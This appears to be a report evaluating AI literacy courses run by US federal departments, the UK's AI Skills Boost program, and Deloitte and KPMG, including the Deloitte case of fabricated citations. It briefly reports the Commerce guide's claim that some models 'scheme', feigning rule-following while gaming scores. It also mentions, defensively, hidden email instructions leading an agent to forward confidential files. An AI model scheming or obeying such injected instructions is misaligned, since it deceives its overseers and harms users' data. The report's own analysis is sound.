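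Other critics want a different kind of course. Lauren McFerran, who directs the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, told NPR that presenting fact-checking as the big danger in AI use is "misleading at best". Workers also worry that they are training a product that will take their job, or that managers will expect impossible productivity. Castleman and colleagues similarly criticize a department that exists to protect workers for including very little about how AI already affects hiring, monitoring and layoffs. They propose a second course, "AI 201", to cover those subjects along with bias, surveillance and the power of large technology companies. Such a course would teach workers a good deal about their position, but it would not by itself make them better at finding a wrong figure in a summary.

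The course also raises questions about who wrote the lessons and who gains from them. Stockton told NPR that the department developed the content and that Arist delivered it free, without a contracting process. Arist says its platform includes AI-powered course creation and names Meta as its advertising partner for the initiative. Castleman and colleagues ran some of the text through Pangram, a tool meant to detect AI writing, which rated the passages 100% AI-generated. They rightly put little weight on that result, but they note that generating the lessons separately would explain why the advice on private data changes from day to day. The list of AI tools on day 5 includes Datawrapper, whose makers told NPR that it doesn't use AI. A careful reader should have caught these problems before the first message went out.

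### The Commerce Department's mandatory course

The US Department of Commerce requires all its federal employees to complete an introductory AI course. According to version 3.0 of its guide *AI at Work*, dated 1 April 2026, the purpose is to build a workforce that is ready for AI and can advance the president's priorities. The guide has a short glossary and a page on what AI can do, followed by many pages on what can go wrong and what staff must do about it. It contains no instruction in prompting.

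The guide's coverage of bias shows how far the two courses differ. Staff read that models trained on real-world data can pick up society's prejudices, that the results may rest on stereotypes about protected groups, and that using them to make decisions about people can lead to illegal discrimination. The guide also covers confidential data in detail. A presentation pasted into a public chatbot may inform answers to a competitor, and companies may keep conversations for 30 days, or in some cases up to five years, even when the user has switched off training.

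According to one sentence in the guide, researchers have found that some very capable models might "scheme", pretending to follow rules while secretly trying to get around them for a better score. This is the only place in either course where a learner could find out that an AI might mislead on purpose, and the guide's reading list includes the OpenAI research on the subject. A Commerce employee who took both courses that week would have read one day that AI doesn't lie and another day that it sometimes does. Both statements are defensible, since making up a citation and gaming a test are different failures, but neither course explains the difference.

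The sentence appears under the heading of reputational risks, next to deepfakes. Staff don't learn what scheming would look like in their own work or what to do if they suspected it. The course could simply advise them to open the files and check when an AI reports that a job is done. Without such advice, the warning has no practical use, so the topic rates only as *named*.

#### The three-step check

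Commerce is more practical about checking facts. It teaches staff to treat an AI's answer as a guess until they have shown it to be true. They first pick out the specific facts, dates and names, then "read laterally", which means leaving the page and searching for the same claims on trusted sites, as fact-checkers do. For images and videos, they look for Content Credentials, a digital label that can record whether AI made a file.

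Suppose an official at the department asks a chatbot for a short note on last year's semiconductor exports. The official would pick out each total and country, look them up on a government statistics site, and find out within minutes whether the figures are correct, so the method suits this task very well.

The three steps suit much office work far less well. If the same official asks an AI to summarize 300 public comments on a proposed fishing rule, no trusted website can confirm that comment 212 objected to the quota, so the official would have to read the comment itself. The three steps don't include checking the AI's output against its source document, which is the check that matters for summaries, minutes and contract notes. They also don't cover omissions, such as when an otherwise accurate summary leaves out forty comments from small boat owners. The Labor Department's four questions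 would at least prompt someone to ask whether the summary was complete.

Commerce gives the better advice on images. The text-message course teaches learners to look for strange hands, warped text and unnatural movement. But according to the Commerce guide, AI can now make video that looks like a real movie, with believable physics and matching sound, so looking for odd hands will miss more and more fakes. Checking for a label of origin is more reliable, although a file without one could still be fake.

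#### Least agency

The guide also has a "Least Agency" rule, which is to give an AI tool only the data and permissions it needs for the job. It resembles the long-standing security rule of giving each program as little access as possible. For an ordinary chatbot, it amounts to sharing data carefully, and Commerce presents it as a way to protect privacy.

The rule matters more for agents. An agent that sorts an official's inbox needs permission to read messages but not to send them. Without permission to send, it can't forward a confidential attachment, even if an instruction hidden in an email prompts it to. The guide gives staff the right rule but never connects it to agents, where they would most need it. It introduces agents as "digital employees" that can work for several minutes without guidance, and its security section covers attackers who trick an AI into treating a dangerous file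 as safe, which is a related but different problem from instructions hidden in a document.

#### Review everything

The Commerce course covers automation bias by name and explains that people often follow wrong AI advice because the AI sounds so confident. To counter this, it teaches staff to review and approve "every single thing" an AI produces before sharing it or using it for a decision.

Verifying everything is a sensible rule for a letter. For the 300 comments, it would mean reading all of them, and the official would have saved no time by using AI. For an agent that has changed 60 files, it would mean opening all 60. People who can't do what a rule requires usually do something easier and call it by the same name, so "review" will come to mean a quick skim. The text-message course handles this better by sorting tasks into low, medium and high stakes and teaching people to take more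 care as the stakes rise, so they know where to spend the little time they have for checking.

The proposed remedy for automation bias is more review, but the bias is a weakness of reviewers. The guide's reading list includes a University of Washington study of hiring, which the guide describes as showing that human reviewers tend to mirror the prejudices of AI tools. Another reviewer in such a process may just approve the result without correcting it. Knowing the term "automation bias" might help a little, though experiments on AI-assisted work suggest that warnings alone change little. The guide has no exercise like the one on the checklist, in which learners review how AI advice changed their answers.

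The guide also addresses only over-reliance on AI. Always treating an answer as a guess is a good defense against that, but nothing in the guide would stop an anxious employee from rejecting good advice or giving up on AI. By contrast, two quiz questions in the text-message course include a wrong answer that suggests ignoring AI altogether because it might make mistakes.

#### What the quiz tests

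The guide contains ten multiple-choice questions. Two cover the definition of generative AI and the arrival of "reasoning" models. Two ask, in different words, how attackers can get malware past an AI, and two ask what Least Agency means. The other four cover opting out of model training, pasting in a secret presentation, copyright in a logo, and automation bias.

No question tests whether staff can carry out the three-step check, so they read about the course's main oversight skill but never use it. No question is about fabricated output either. Many of the wrong answers are as silly as the Labor Department's. For example, the answers to a question about protecting data include changing the privacy settings, using AI only on weekends and typing in capitals. The published guide prints the correct answer below each question. According to the US Department of Commerce's course page, staff get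 credit by reviewing the guide and then submitting a completion form. The page does not mention a pass mark.

The quiz also has small errors. One question refers to a "Copy-Paste Trap" section that version 3.0 doesn't contain. Another asks which situation illustrates automation bias "as meaningful human control", when automation bias is a failure of human control. The three steps miss errors like these because a reader can find them only by comparing the questions with the guide, not by checking outside websites.

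*Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Epley, 2025), by the department's chief AI officer, describes a wider two-phase program to give every employee foundational and applied knowledge of AI by early 2026. The first phase consists of an awareness assessment, two core courses and an optional "AI Conversation Simulator". The second offers modules by role, including one on data privacy and one on decision-making. Only the simulator seems to offer practice.

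Epley's plan also exposes a gap in what the guide teaches about rules. Under the department's AI policy, staff may use only systems that the chief information officer has approved. The guide tells staff to use AI for approved purposes and to follow "company policies", but it doesn't list approved tools or mention the approval rule. It recommends that people with highly sensitive tasks look for professional-grade tools that keep no data, and an employee who signed up for one on that advice could break the policy. The guide also tells staff to report misuse, security issues and questionable outputs, but it gives no phone number, email address or office name. A department can include such details when it trains its own employees, although a public course for millions of people can't.

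### The two courses against the checklist

The table applies the checklist to all three documents. The framework is an outline for trainers, so its column shows only whether the framework lists each topic.

| Topic | Labor framework | "Make America AI-Ready" | Commerce's "AI at Work" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fabricated output | Listed | Explained | Explained |
| 2. Sycophancy | Not listed | Absent | Absent |
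| 3. Bias | Not listed | Explained in one sentence | Explained, including illegal discrimination |
| 4. Agents and prompt injection | Not listed | Absent | Named: agents as a new ability, with a rule on permissions |
| 5. Deceptive models | Not listed | Absent | Named in one sentence |
| 6. Checking an output | Listed | Explained, with one exercise that nobody marks | Explained |
| 7. Automation bias | Listed as over-reliance | Named, without the term | Explained |
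| 8. Stopping, overriding, reporting | Listed | Named: when to discard an answer, nothing on reporting | Named: a duty to report, no contact |
| 9. Confidential data | Listed | Explained, after exercises that pull the other way | Explained |
| 10. Deceptive or unlawful use | Listed | Absent | Explained, chiefly copyright and discrimination |

The Commerce course covers nine of the ten topics and the Labor Department's text-message course covers six, but neither takes any topic to the *practised* level, so they are closer than the difference in coverage suggests. The Labor Department course has learners do something every day, but most of the tasks are drawing, making a song, photographing the fridge or asking a chatbot how AI could help them. By the end, learners have practised using AI but only read about its failures. Commerce employees read about more failures but don't practise anything.

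The courses' different audiences justify some of the difference. A member of the public who has never used a chatbot would probably quit after a first lesson on scheming models. Federal employees handle other people's data and make decisions about those people, so their employer has good reason to teach the risks first. Still, each department would have gained from the other's work. Commerce could have adapted the Labor Department's restaurant exercise to one of its own documents, and the Labor Department could have added Commerce's material on data retention to its fourth lesson.

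All three omit sycophancy, which is harder to excuse because it affects beginners and officials alike, and the checklist's exercise for it takes two minutes and no technical background. The framework also omits bias, and the text-message course has only one sentence on it. But bias is a main subject at Commerce under the same administration, so the omission doesn't look like a government-wide decision.

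### Enrolment, completion and learning

The Labor Department described the results as positive within about a week of the launch. Stockton spoke of "tremendous positive feedback" and of users of all ages, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOL's AI-Ready Initiative Gains Early Traction with Nationwide Rollout*. That article, the department's launch statement and the independent reviews contain no figures for how many people enrolled, finished or learned anything. State agencies helped publicize the course. California's employment department, for example, announced it to its workforce system on 3 April, according to California EDD's *DOL Free Artificial Intelligence Literacy Course* (2026).

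The figures probably exist. Arist advertises real-time analytics on its platform, and a course run by text message records each reply. Commerce's completion forms could show how many employees submitted one, but not what those employees know. Either department could find out more without running an experiment. Commerce, for example, could give staff the same one-page AI summary with three planted errors before and after the course, and count how many errors they found each time.

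The only result anyone has described is about usage. Arist's chief executive, Michael Ioffe, told a conference in late March that early data showed the course "very, very meaningfully increases AI usage", Michigan Public reports. The seven-day course had launched on 24 March, so few people can have finished it by then, unless Ioffe had data from an earlier trial. More use is also an ambiguous result. If people draft twice as many letters with AI and check them no more carefully than before, about twice as many wrong dates will reach customers.

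At the end, the course asks one question about behavior, which is how often learners now use AI. It challenges those who answer "occasionally" to pick one more routine task for AI and applauds those who use it a few times a week. The lowest answer is "Not yet, but I'm more open to it now", which leaves no option for someone who has decided, after a week of lessons, to use AI less or to check it more.

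## The United Kingdom's national program and the courses AI companies supply

The US Labor Department published its own lessons and sent them by text message. The UK government instead wrote a standard about a page long, checked existing company courses against it, and now gives a badge to anyone who finishes a course that passed. What British workers learn about AI's failures therefore depends on how much the standard requires and what the companies choose to teach beyond that.

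The program, AI Skills Boost, aims to reach 10 million workers by 2030, nearly a third of the workforce, according to the UK government's press release *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands* (28 January 2026). The courses are on the AI Skills Hub, a website that the consultancy PwC UK (2026) designed with Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. The eleven founding partners include Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, Barclays and BT. Partners that joined in January include the National Health Service and several business associations, whose role is mainly to bring in learners.

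A visitor to the AI Skills Hub creates an account, browses a catalogue and follows a link to the supplier's platform. In *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'*, an analysis for the further education newspaper FE Week, Patel (2026) counted more than 590 courses, about 60% of which charge a fee. Only 14 had passed the government's check when the expanded hub opened, according to *The UK government's AI skills programme betrays UK workers*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly by academics and campaigners. These 14, the ones that lead to the badge, are free and take between 20 minutes and a day.

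### What the benchmark asks for

Two weeks before the launch, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the companies' training would cover responsible and ethical use. Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026) is the document that gives this promise some content. Skills England is the government's skills agency, and its benchmark consists of six skills in three groups:

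- Technical: writing clear instructions for AI tools, and using AI to support routine tasks.
- Non-technical: using simple software that automates work, and adjusting an AI tool to get better results.
- Responsible and ethical: understanding the risks and consequences of AI use, and analysing information with AI tools.

Four of the six are about getting work out of AI, one is about risk, and the last, "analysing information", is a mixture. It includes checking outputs for accuracy and spotting errors, but also recognising patterns and trends, which is ordinary data work. *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026), a blog post by the agency's chair, gives a short list of what the benchmark includes. The item closest to "analysing information" on that list is "using simple AI dashboards to interpret data trends", and the list doesn't mention checking outputs.

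The table compares the benchmark with the ten-item checklist. As with the Labor Department's framework, it shows only whether the benchmark lists a topic.

| Topic | Skills England benchmark |
|---|---|
| 1. Fabricated output | Listed as inaccuracy |
| 2. Sycophancy | Not listed |
| 3. Bias | Not listed |
| 4. Agents and prompt injection | Not listed |
| 5. Deceptive models | Not listed |
| 6. Checking an output | Listed: checking for accuracy and spotting errors |
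| 7. Automation bias | Partly: deciding when to rely on AI and when on one's own judgement |
| 8. Stopping, overriding, reporting | Not listed |
| 9. Confidential data | Partly: choosing privacy settings |
| 10. Deceptive or unlawful use | Not listed |

That is two topics in full and two in part, compared with six in the Labor Department's framework. A supplier could cover any of the missing topics under "risks and consequences" but doesn't have to, so a course could pass with just a paragraph on job losses under that heading.

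An assistant at a letting agency who has earned the badge might give a chatbot a twelve-page inspection report and ask for a summary to send to the landlord. The summary might list the boiler as passed, although the inspector never got into the boiler cupboard. The benchmark rightly includes checking output for accuracy, but it doesn't mention going back to the report, and another of its skills, adjusting the tool to get better results, could lead the assistant to ask the chatbot again instead. The report also contains the tenant's phone number and a note about the tenant's health. The benchmark addresses this only through privacy settings, which don't settle whether the note should be in a chatbot at all. If the agency's software then emails the summary to the landlord automatically, the assistant is using a skill from the second group, but the benchmark doesn't include checking the summary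 before it is sent.

The problem is worse in the shortest badge courses. A course must cover all six skills to qualify, so a 20-minute course that divides its time evenly spends just over three minutes on each. That is about enough time to read a page on hallucination, but not to search a document for an invented figure and find out whether you picked the right one.

The UK set its national standard unusually early. Learning News, a trade site, notes that in earlier shifts such as office computing, definitions of the necessary skills tended to follow adoption. An early standard gives employers something to ask for, but it also fixes a description of AI that may become outdated. The benchmark for the program's foundation courses describes a person typing instructions into a simple tool and leaves out agents. Yet in the press release that accompanied it, the UK chief executive of Salesforce,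 a founding partner, talked about equipping the workforce "to manage autonomous AI agents".

Employers seem to want more training on safe use. *AI skills at work* (Slater, 2026) reports on workshops, case studies and an employer survey that Royal Holloway, University of London ran with Skills England. Consistent problems included uncertainty about safe and responsible use, and training that felt generic or remote from real work. The CBI, a business lobby and a partner in AI Skills Boost, calls in its *AI Skills Report* for a UK AI literacy standard to give the whole workforce a consistent baseline for responsible use.

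### What the badge certifies

Smith writes that the badge confirms people "have learned all the AI foundation skills". Skills England goes further and tells employers that the badge helps them know a worker can use simple AI tools safely, effectively and responsibly. To earn it, a person must complete a course covering all six skills.

The program centrally checks only the last of these three claims. Skills England assessed the courses but not the people who take them. The benchmark sets no common test or pass mark, so whether a learner has to answer anything correctly depends on each supplier's quiz. An employer who sees the badge on a CV knows that the applicant finished a course whose contents matched the benchmark's list at the time of assessment. That is useful to know for some jobs, but it is poor evidence that the applicant would notice the problem with the boiler.

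Interface borrows from the benchmark for the middle tier of its proposed EU framework, but it would require a validated test before any certificate, whereas the UK issued its badge first.

### Inside the company courses

*Free AI classes now open to every UK adult* (Wade, 2026), a guide on a consumer finance site, names four of the more substantial courses on the hub: Google's "Introduction to Generative AI", Accenture's "Digital Skills: Artificial Intelligence", IBM's "Getting started with AI", and "Learn AI for Business Success" from Microsoft and the training company Founderz. Wade sums up their subjects as the evolution of AI, prompt engineering and the use of AI tools in real workflows. The summary includes no risk topic, though a short consumer guide could easily leave out a unit on errors.

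The better-known company courses vary quite a lot in how much room they give to risk. Google AI Essentials is not among Wade's four, but a separate government learning site, Government Digital and Data's *Artificial intelligence fundamentals*, lists it for beginners. When Google launched it on the course platform Coursera in 2024, it had five modules: "Introduction to AI", "Maximize Productivity With AI Tools", "Discover the Art of Prompting", "Use AI Responsibly" and "Stay Ahead of the AI Curve". One module in five covered responsible use, close to the benchmark's one skill in six, and it came fourth, after two modules on using the tools and writing prompts. The Labor Department's text-message course has the same order and puts most of its privacy advice on the last day. People who drop out of a self-paced course have usually done the early modules, so they are more likely to miss lessons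 on responsible use that come late.

Anthropic developed its AI Fluency course with two academics and released it in 2025. The course teaches four abilities, which it calls delegation, description, discernment and diligence. Delegation means deciding what to hand to an AI and what to keep. Description is roughly prompting. Discernment means judging both what the AI produces and how it went about the task, and diligence means taking responsibility for the result and being open about AI's part in it. Discernment and diligence are forms of oversight, and delegation includes deciding not to use AI for something. On paper this is a much better balance than the benchmark's, even though Anthropic earns money when people use its chatbot.

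Neither the course outline nor the badge shows how a topic is taught. "Discernment" could mean an exercise in which learners look for a planted error (*practised* on the checklist) or a video about why looking for errors matters (*explained*).

### Whether suppliers should teach this

The most sustained criticism of the program concerns who does the teaching. In *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'* (Carmi, Duarte and colleagues, 2026), five academics and campaigners object that the 14 foundation courses come exclusively from big US organisations, which promote their own platforms and train people on them. (Smith names Dublin-based Accenture among the developers, so "exclusively" is a little strong.) They compare the arrangement with Google's efforts in schools, where a company slide that came out in US court proceedings reads "You get that loyalty early, and potentially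 for life." The slide shows that someone at Google thought of teaching as a way to win customers, but it is about children and doesn't show that the company's adult courses mislead anyone.

All five also signed the Computer Weekly article, so the two pieces represent one group's view. The argument may still be right, but the group has a stake in it, because Carmi and colleagues want the money and the work to go to local organisations that already teach AI literacy, and Duarte runs one.

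There is a good case for having AI companies supply the courses. They see how their products fail across millions of users, and they know well before a college lecturer could when a new version has fixed one fault and introduced another. They also reach many people. In the government's press release, Microsoft says it has trained more than 1.5 million people in AI in the UK, and Google reports training 1.2 million people across Britain since 2015. OpenAI's training arm, OpenAI Academy, counted 250 events and 4 million "engagements" in its first two years, according to a notice carried by Newsroom America, though an engagement could be anything from a finished course to a page view. The companies deliver the Boost courses at no cost to the government, as Narayan told Parliament in April 2026. Suppliers also have their own reasons to teach people to check a chatbot's output, since a lawyer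 who files invented cases is bad publicity for the chatbot too.

The companies' interests and the learner's overlap a good deal, but they differ at fairly specific points. A supplier gains nothing by teaching that some tasks are better done without AI, or by publishing how often its product gets a contract date wrong. It has little reason to subtract checking time from the time saved, even where checking a ten-minute draft takes half an hour. When an answer is bad, telling learners to improve the prompt keeps them using the product, whereas telling them to look the answer up themselves doesn't. If supplier interest shapes the courses, we would expect them to be decent on hallucination and on checking in general, but to teach little about when to stop using AI. Carmi and colleagues criticize this gap, arguing that the courses leave out how to negotiate the use of AI at work and whether to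 use it at all. They present this as a matter of democracy and workers' rights, but it is also part of oversight, since declining to use a tool for a task it does badly is the easiest way to avoid its errors.

The evidence that suppliers cause the emphasis on use is weaker than the critics suggest. The Labor Department says it developed the content of its own course, which similarly leans towards use. Anthropic, a supplier, gave half its framework to judgment and responsibility. The sponsor's aims seem to matter at least as much as who makes the course, and the British sponsor wants adoption. According to the press release, the aim is to make Britain the fastest-adopting AI country in the G7. Smith begins the case for the benchmark by citing AI's potential to add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. The Computer Weekly article traces that figure to a consultancy's report on the benefits of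 Google's technologies.

The course suppliers have an interest in the outcome of the assessment, which isn't very independent of industry. Skills England developed the benchmark with industry experts, and Smith says it worked "rapidly" with technology companies on the choice of courses. Smith also co-chairs the Digital Skills Council, an advisory body whose members, Patel reports, include senior figures from Multiverse and techUK, both partners in the program. Nobody has shown that these ties led to a lenient assessment, but the agency hasn't published how each of the 14 courses met each of the six skills, which would be an easy way to address the concern.

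Skills England could fix this without losing the suppliers' reach and knowledge by writing one short test and requiring every badge course to end with it. Learners would check an AI-drafted document with a few planted errors against its source, then answer a question about whether AI should have done the task. Each company could still teach in its own way, and learners' scores would show which way worked.

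### Complaints about the hub, and what they cover

Press criticism has mostly been about the hub as a website. Content Design London's *AI Skills Hub* reports an online review by professional content designers, who found accessibility failures, circular navigation and no clear account of what a learner would be able to do afterwards. They concluded that a single page with 14 links would have been enough. According to Computer Weekly, some courses in the wider catalogue were ten years old or didn't exist, and one misrepresented UK copyright and other intellectual property law. That course's creators said nobody had consulted them before the hub linked to it.

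These are serious faults in a government site, particularly the legal one, since a worker might act on it. But as far as the critics show, they concern the wider catalogue of nearly 600 courses, not the 14 badge courses that Skills England checked. If anything, they are a reason to check more, because those 14 are about 2% of the catalogue and anyone who scrolls past them finds unassessed material.

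Far fewer people have looked at what the UK courses teach. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, warned on launch day that workers would need to know more than "just how to prompt a chatbot", Capital FM reported, but it was commenting on the idea of the program. These criticisms include no published British equivalent of the lesson-by-lesson reviews of the American text-message course from Princeton and from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, so the best-known complaints about the UK courses are about their ownership, their price and the site that links to them.

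### What the government counts

The most commonly cited figure for the program is one million courses delivered since June 2025. According to the press release's notes, this is based on self-reported calculations by 11 industry partners. Patel adds that it includes courses taken by the partners' own employees, and that the department refused to break it down by partner or course because of "commercial sensitivity".

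The million courses also provide very little evidence about the benchmark, because practically all of them were over before Skills England published it on 28 January 2026. They ran between June 2025 and January 2026, as a ministerial answer of 5 June 2026 confirms. The million is also a count of courses, while the target is a number of workers. A member of Parliament had asked how many individuals had taken courses, and the June answer gave the same million and the number of registered learners on the hub, which was 65,965 on 24 April.

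Registrations had stood at 55,952 on 19 March, according to Baroness Lloyd of Effra's written answer for the government, so the hub was gaining about 280 people a day, a pace of roughly 100,000 a year. The target can be met only if the partners' training elsewhere accounts for nearly all of it, and outsiders can't inspect that part.

The UK ran a similar program in 2020, when the Department for Education spent more than £1 million on the skills toolkits, an online platform of free digital and numeracy courses. FE Week later found that the published take-up figures counted web hits as registrations and counted some users as having completed a course after three minutes on a page. The statistics regulator raised concerns, the department paused publication of the figures, and the platform closed after two years. Sue Pember of HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, told Patel that the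 lesson was to look at take-up and outcomes rather than headline registrations.

The government does plan to look at outcomes. According to Lloyd's answer, it will judge value for money on the hub's £4 million contract first by user engagement, platform usage and uptake, then by surveys on improved skills, employability and access to AI resources, and finally by productivity gains such as cost savings, time efficiencies and wider adoption of AI. These measures go well beyond course completion. But self-reported skill is a doubtful guide to whether people catch errors, and the list has no measure of errors caught, confidential data kept out of chatbots or problems reported. An assistant who saves half an hour by pasting the tenant's health record into a chatbot and forwarding the summary unread would count towards both time efficiency and adoption.

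## Training inside companies: what is taught and what is measured

Private employers rarely publish the courses they give their own staff. The Commerce Department's guide is public, but much of what is known about AI training at the big accounting and consulting firms came out because something had gone wrong. Deloitte described its training to the Australian government when it had to explain invented references in a report. KPMG Australia's compulsory AI course made the news when the firm fined a partner for cheating on the test. Neither account includes the course's length, slides or questions, and two firms that had problems to explain may not be typical of banks or retailers.

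Deloitte described its training in a letter of 2 September 2025, which Australia's Department of Finance released under freedom of information law. Deloitte wrote that everyone on the team had received training in using generative AI responsibly. The training covered the firm's rules for its in-house chatbot and for public tools, the limits of the technology, data and confidentiality, and "the importance of reviewing all outputs against source materials". That covers four of the ten topics on the checklist: fabricated output (if "limits" includes it), checking, confidential data and forbidden use. Deloitte did not mention sycophancy, bias, agents, deceptive models, automation bias, or when to stop the AI and report a problem. The course may cover some of these, since the letter describes it in a single sentence.

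The part about source materials goes beyond the Commerce Department's three-step check, which omits that comparison.

KPMG Australia's course came with a reference manual and an open-book test, according to HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*. The reports on the case do not cover the course's topics, so it can't be rated against the checklist.

### What workers report

Surveys cover many more employers, but in less detail. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026) covers 5,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Brazil and Singapore. Of those who use AI, 56% had received no security or privacy training on it. Among people who use AI at work, 32% had given it sensitive company information without their employer knowing, and 43% said their employer had not clearly explained what they may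 share with it.

The untrained share of AI users has barely moved, from 55% in the National Cybersecurity Alliance's 2024 survey to 58% in 2025, according to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*. AI use rose from 65% of respondents to 80% between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. Multiplying AI use by the untrained share gives the share of all respondents who use AI without such training, which went from about 38% to 45%. Part of that rise probably comes from the 2026 survey dropping Germany and Australia, where roughly half of respondents used no AI in 2025.

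The same caution applies to the fall in the share of people who admit sharing sensitive information, from 43% in 2025 to 32% in 2026. The answers also depend on what people consider sensitive. CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-2026* (2025) reproduces the question, which asks people whether they have "ever shared sensitive work information" in this way. A payroll clerk who doesn't think of a list of names and start dates as sensitive will answer no. A company that taught its staff well what counts as sensitive could therefore see more of them admit to sharing it the following year.

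CybSafe, which produces the surveys with the Alliance, sells software for managing security behaviour, so it gains if employers believe that their staff are a risk. Its introduction to the 2025 report rounds 43% up to "half of employees". The finding on training is probably sound, though, because other surveys have produced similar figures. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) cites a finding that almost half of Canadian workers who used AI tools at work had no formal training. In November, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Nearly Half of Canadian Workers Have No Employer Guidance* (2026) reported that a similar share of office workers had no guidance on safe use. The questions and populations differ, so the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate than "about half".

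These figures cover training in general, or security and privacy, and none measures the share of workers who have learned to check an AI's output. This gap is serious because someone who has learned to keep client files out of a public chatbot counts as trained in the Alliance's survey, as the Deloitte team would have, but may still send a client an invented statistic.

### Deloitte's references

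In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for A$440,000 (about US$290,000) to review an IT system that helps automate welfare penalties. The department agreed to one use of AI, a ChatGPT-based tool on its own servers to help analyse the system's code.

Shortly before delivering the report, the Deloitte team also used AI for two jobs outside that agreement. It gave AI tools the list of sources and the draft citations, and asked for completed citations in the right style. It also gave them a prepared summary of a federal court case and asked for a shorter one. Both jobs look clerical, which may be why nobody treated them as risky. But a chatbot asked to complete a citation can fill in missing details, even the title, with text that is merely likely. And comparing the shorter case summary with the first one, rather than with the court's judgment,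 would not reveal an error already in the first.

Five pages of the 4 July 2025 report cited a nonexistent book attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford. The report also contained a fabricated quotation from the court judgment. Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the AI's output and corrected some errors but had not found all of them.

Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found the fake references by reading the report. He had never heard of Crawford's book and thought its title preposterous (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Most of them would have failed a library catalogue search, but one was harder to catch because it cited an article by Terry Carney under the wrong title, in a journal issue where Carney really had published. The report used it to support a point about software design. Someone checking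 only that the article existed could have corrected the title and moved on. According to a journalist's enquiry to the department, the real article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

Deloitte then handled disclosure badly. It told the Department of Finance that the employment department knew the cause of the errors. The employment department replied that nobody had told it about generative AI, and Deloitte withdrew the statement on 12 September, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. The department asked for the last instalment of A$97,587.11 back, citing the errors and Deloitte's admission that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. Officials confirmed to senators that the refund was that size, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The refund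 is less than a quarter of the contract's value and about a third of the A$300,000 that Howell gives as the upper limit of Deloitte's loss.

Deloitte maintains that the errors did not affect its findings. Rudge disputes this. The corrected version replaced single fake references with five or more real ones, which suggests to Rudge that the original claims were not based on any particular source.

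The case is good evidence that people can receive the right advice and still miss what it warns them about. The training may still have helped, since the reviewers corrected some errors and there was no untrained team doing the same job for comparison. It is unclear whether the training included any practice. If it was only a slide telling people to compare outputs with sources, it reached only the *explained* level. Deloitte responded with a new review under its chief risk officer, in which people checked the references by hand without AI. This changed who checks the work and how, which a course alone doesn't do.

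Similar errors have appeared since. Fortune (2025) reported in November that a Deloitte report for a government in Canada contained fabricated research. In June 2026 KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after UBS, the NHS and other organisations said its claims about their use of AI were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero, which sells a tool for detecting AI-written text, attributes those errors to hallucination. KPMG could have checked its claims about UBS by emailing the bank before publication. These cases suggest that the Australian report was not an isolated failure, but without knowing what the teams had learned, we can't tell whether better training would have prevented the errors.

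### The partner who used AI on the AI test

The KPMG partner, a registered company auditor, took the firm's mandatory AI training in July 2025. Staff could download the reference manual and consult it during the test, but they could not upload it to an AI tool. The partner uploaded it to answer a question. KPMG detected this through its monitoring in August, and the partner had to forfeit more than A$10,000 in future income and retake the test. The partner also reported the breach to the accountants' professional body, which opened its own investigation.

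It was one of 28 cases that KPMG Australia had found since July, and the others involved managers or more junior staff. The firm has about 10,000 people and runs more than 20,000 internal tests a year. If staff take those tests evenly through the year, 28 cases by mid-February come to about one test in 450, not counting any cases the monitoring missed.

Andrew Yates, then chief executive of KPMG Australia, called the use of AI in internal tests "a very hard thing to get on top of" in The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026). Staff were cheating on the firm's tests before chatbots. Ho's *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors* reports that a US audit regulator fined the firm US$450,000 in 2021 over staff who cheated on internal training tests.

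The partner broke a rule about exams, which doesn't show that the course failed to teach the partner about AI. The partner may have known the rule well. People often know what to do and don't do it. *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2026-2027* (Dobrontei, 2026) finds that 21% of respondents can make a strong password but don't bother. It is also unclear from the press accounts whether the AI's answer was right or whether the partner checked it against the manual, which would be more useful to know about an auditor.

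The case is more damaging to the test, because a question that a chatbot can answer from the manual mostly measures whether someone can look things up. An open-book test like this can still make people read the manual, and that may be its only purpose. But a pass is weak evidence that an auditor would notice when an AI tool has misread a client's accounts. The test also forbids a skill that staff might use the same day, since many people now ask chatbots to find answers in long manuals as part of ordinary office work.

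### What the firms count

The two cases show unusually clearly what large employers record about AI training. The table compares these records with the four kinds of outcome from the first section, and adds a measure for each that would reveal more about oversight.

| Outcome | What Deloitte or KPMG has made public | A more revealing figure |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Deloitte: the whole team had received training | Share of staff who finished an exercise with planted errors |
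| Knowledge | KPMG: more than 20,000 open-book tests a year, on all subjects | Errors found in a flawed draft |
| Behaviour | KPMG: 28 people caught using AI in tests | Client files uploaded to tools the firm hasn't approved |
| Harm avoided | Deloitte: reviewers corrected "some errors" | Errors caught before delivery, next to errors that clients or readers found afterwards |

Deloitte could have calculated the most useful figure in the table, the share of AI errors that reviewers catch. Its reviewers had corrected some errors and missed others, but the firm's letter doesn't include either count. If they had caught 30 errors and missed ten, for example, the firm would know that its checks stop three errors in four, and could see whether a new course or a second reviewer raised that share.

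Firms can observe how staff behave when they want to. KPMG, for example, detects people who use AI during a test and has promised to publish the number of cases with its annual results. It could probably also count how often staff put client documents into unapproved chatbots. Staff might reasonably object to such close monitoring, but an auditor's clients have a stronger interest in the chatbot count than in the exam results.

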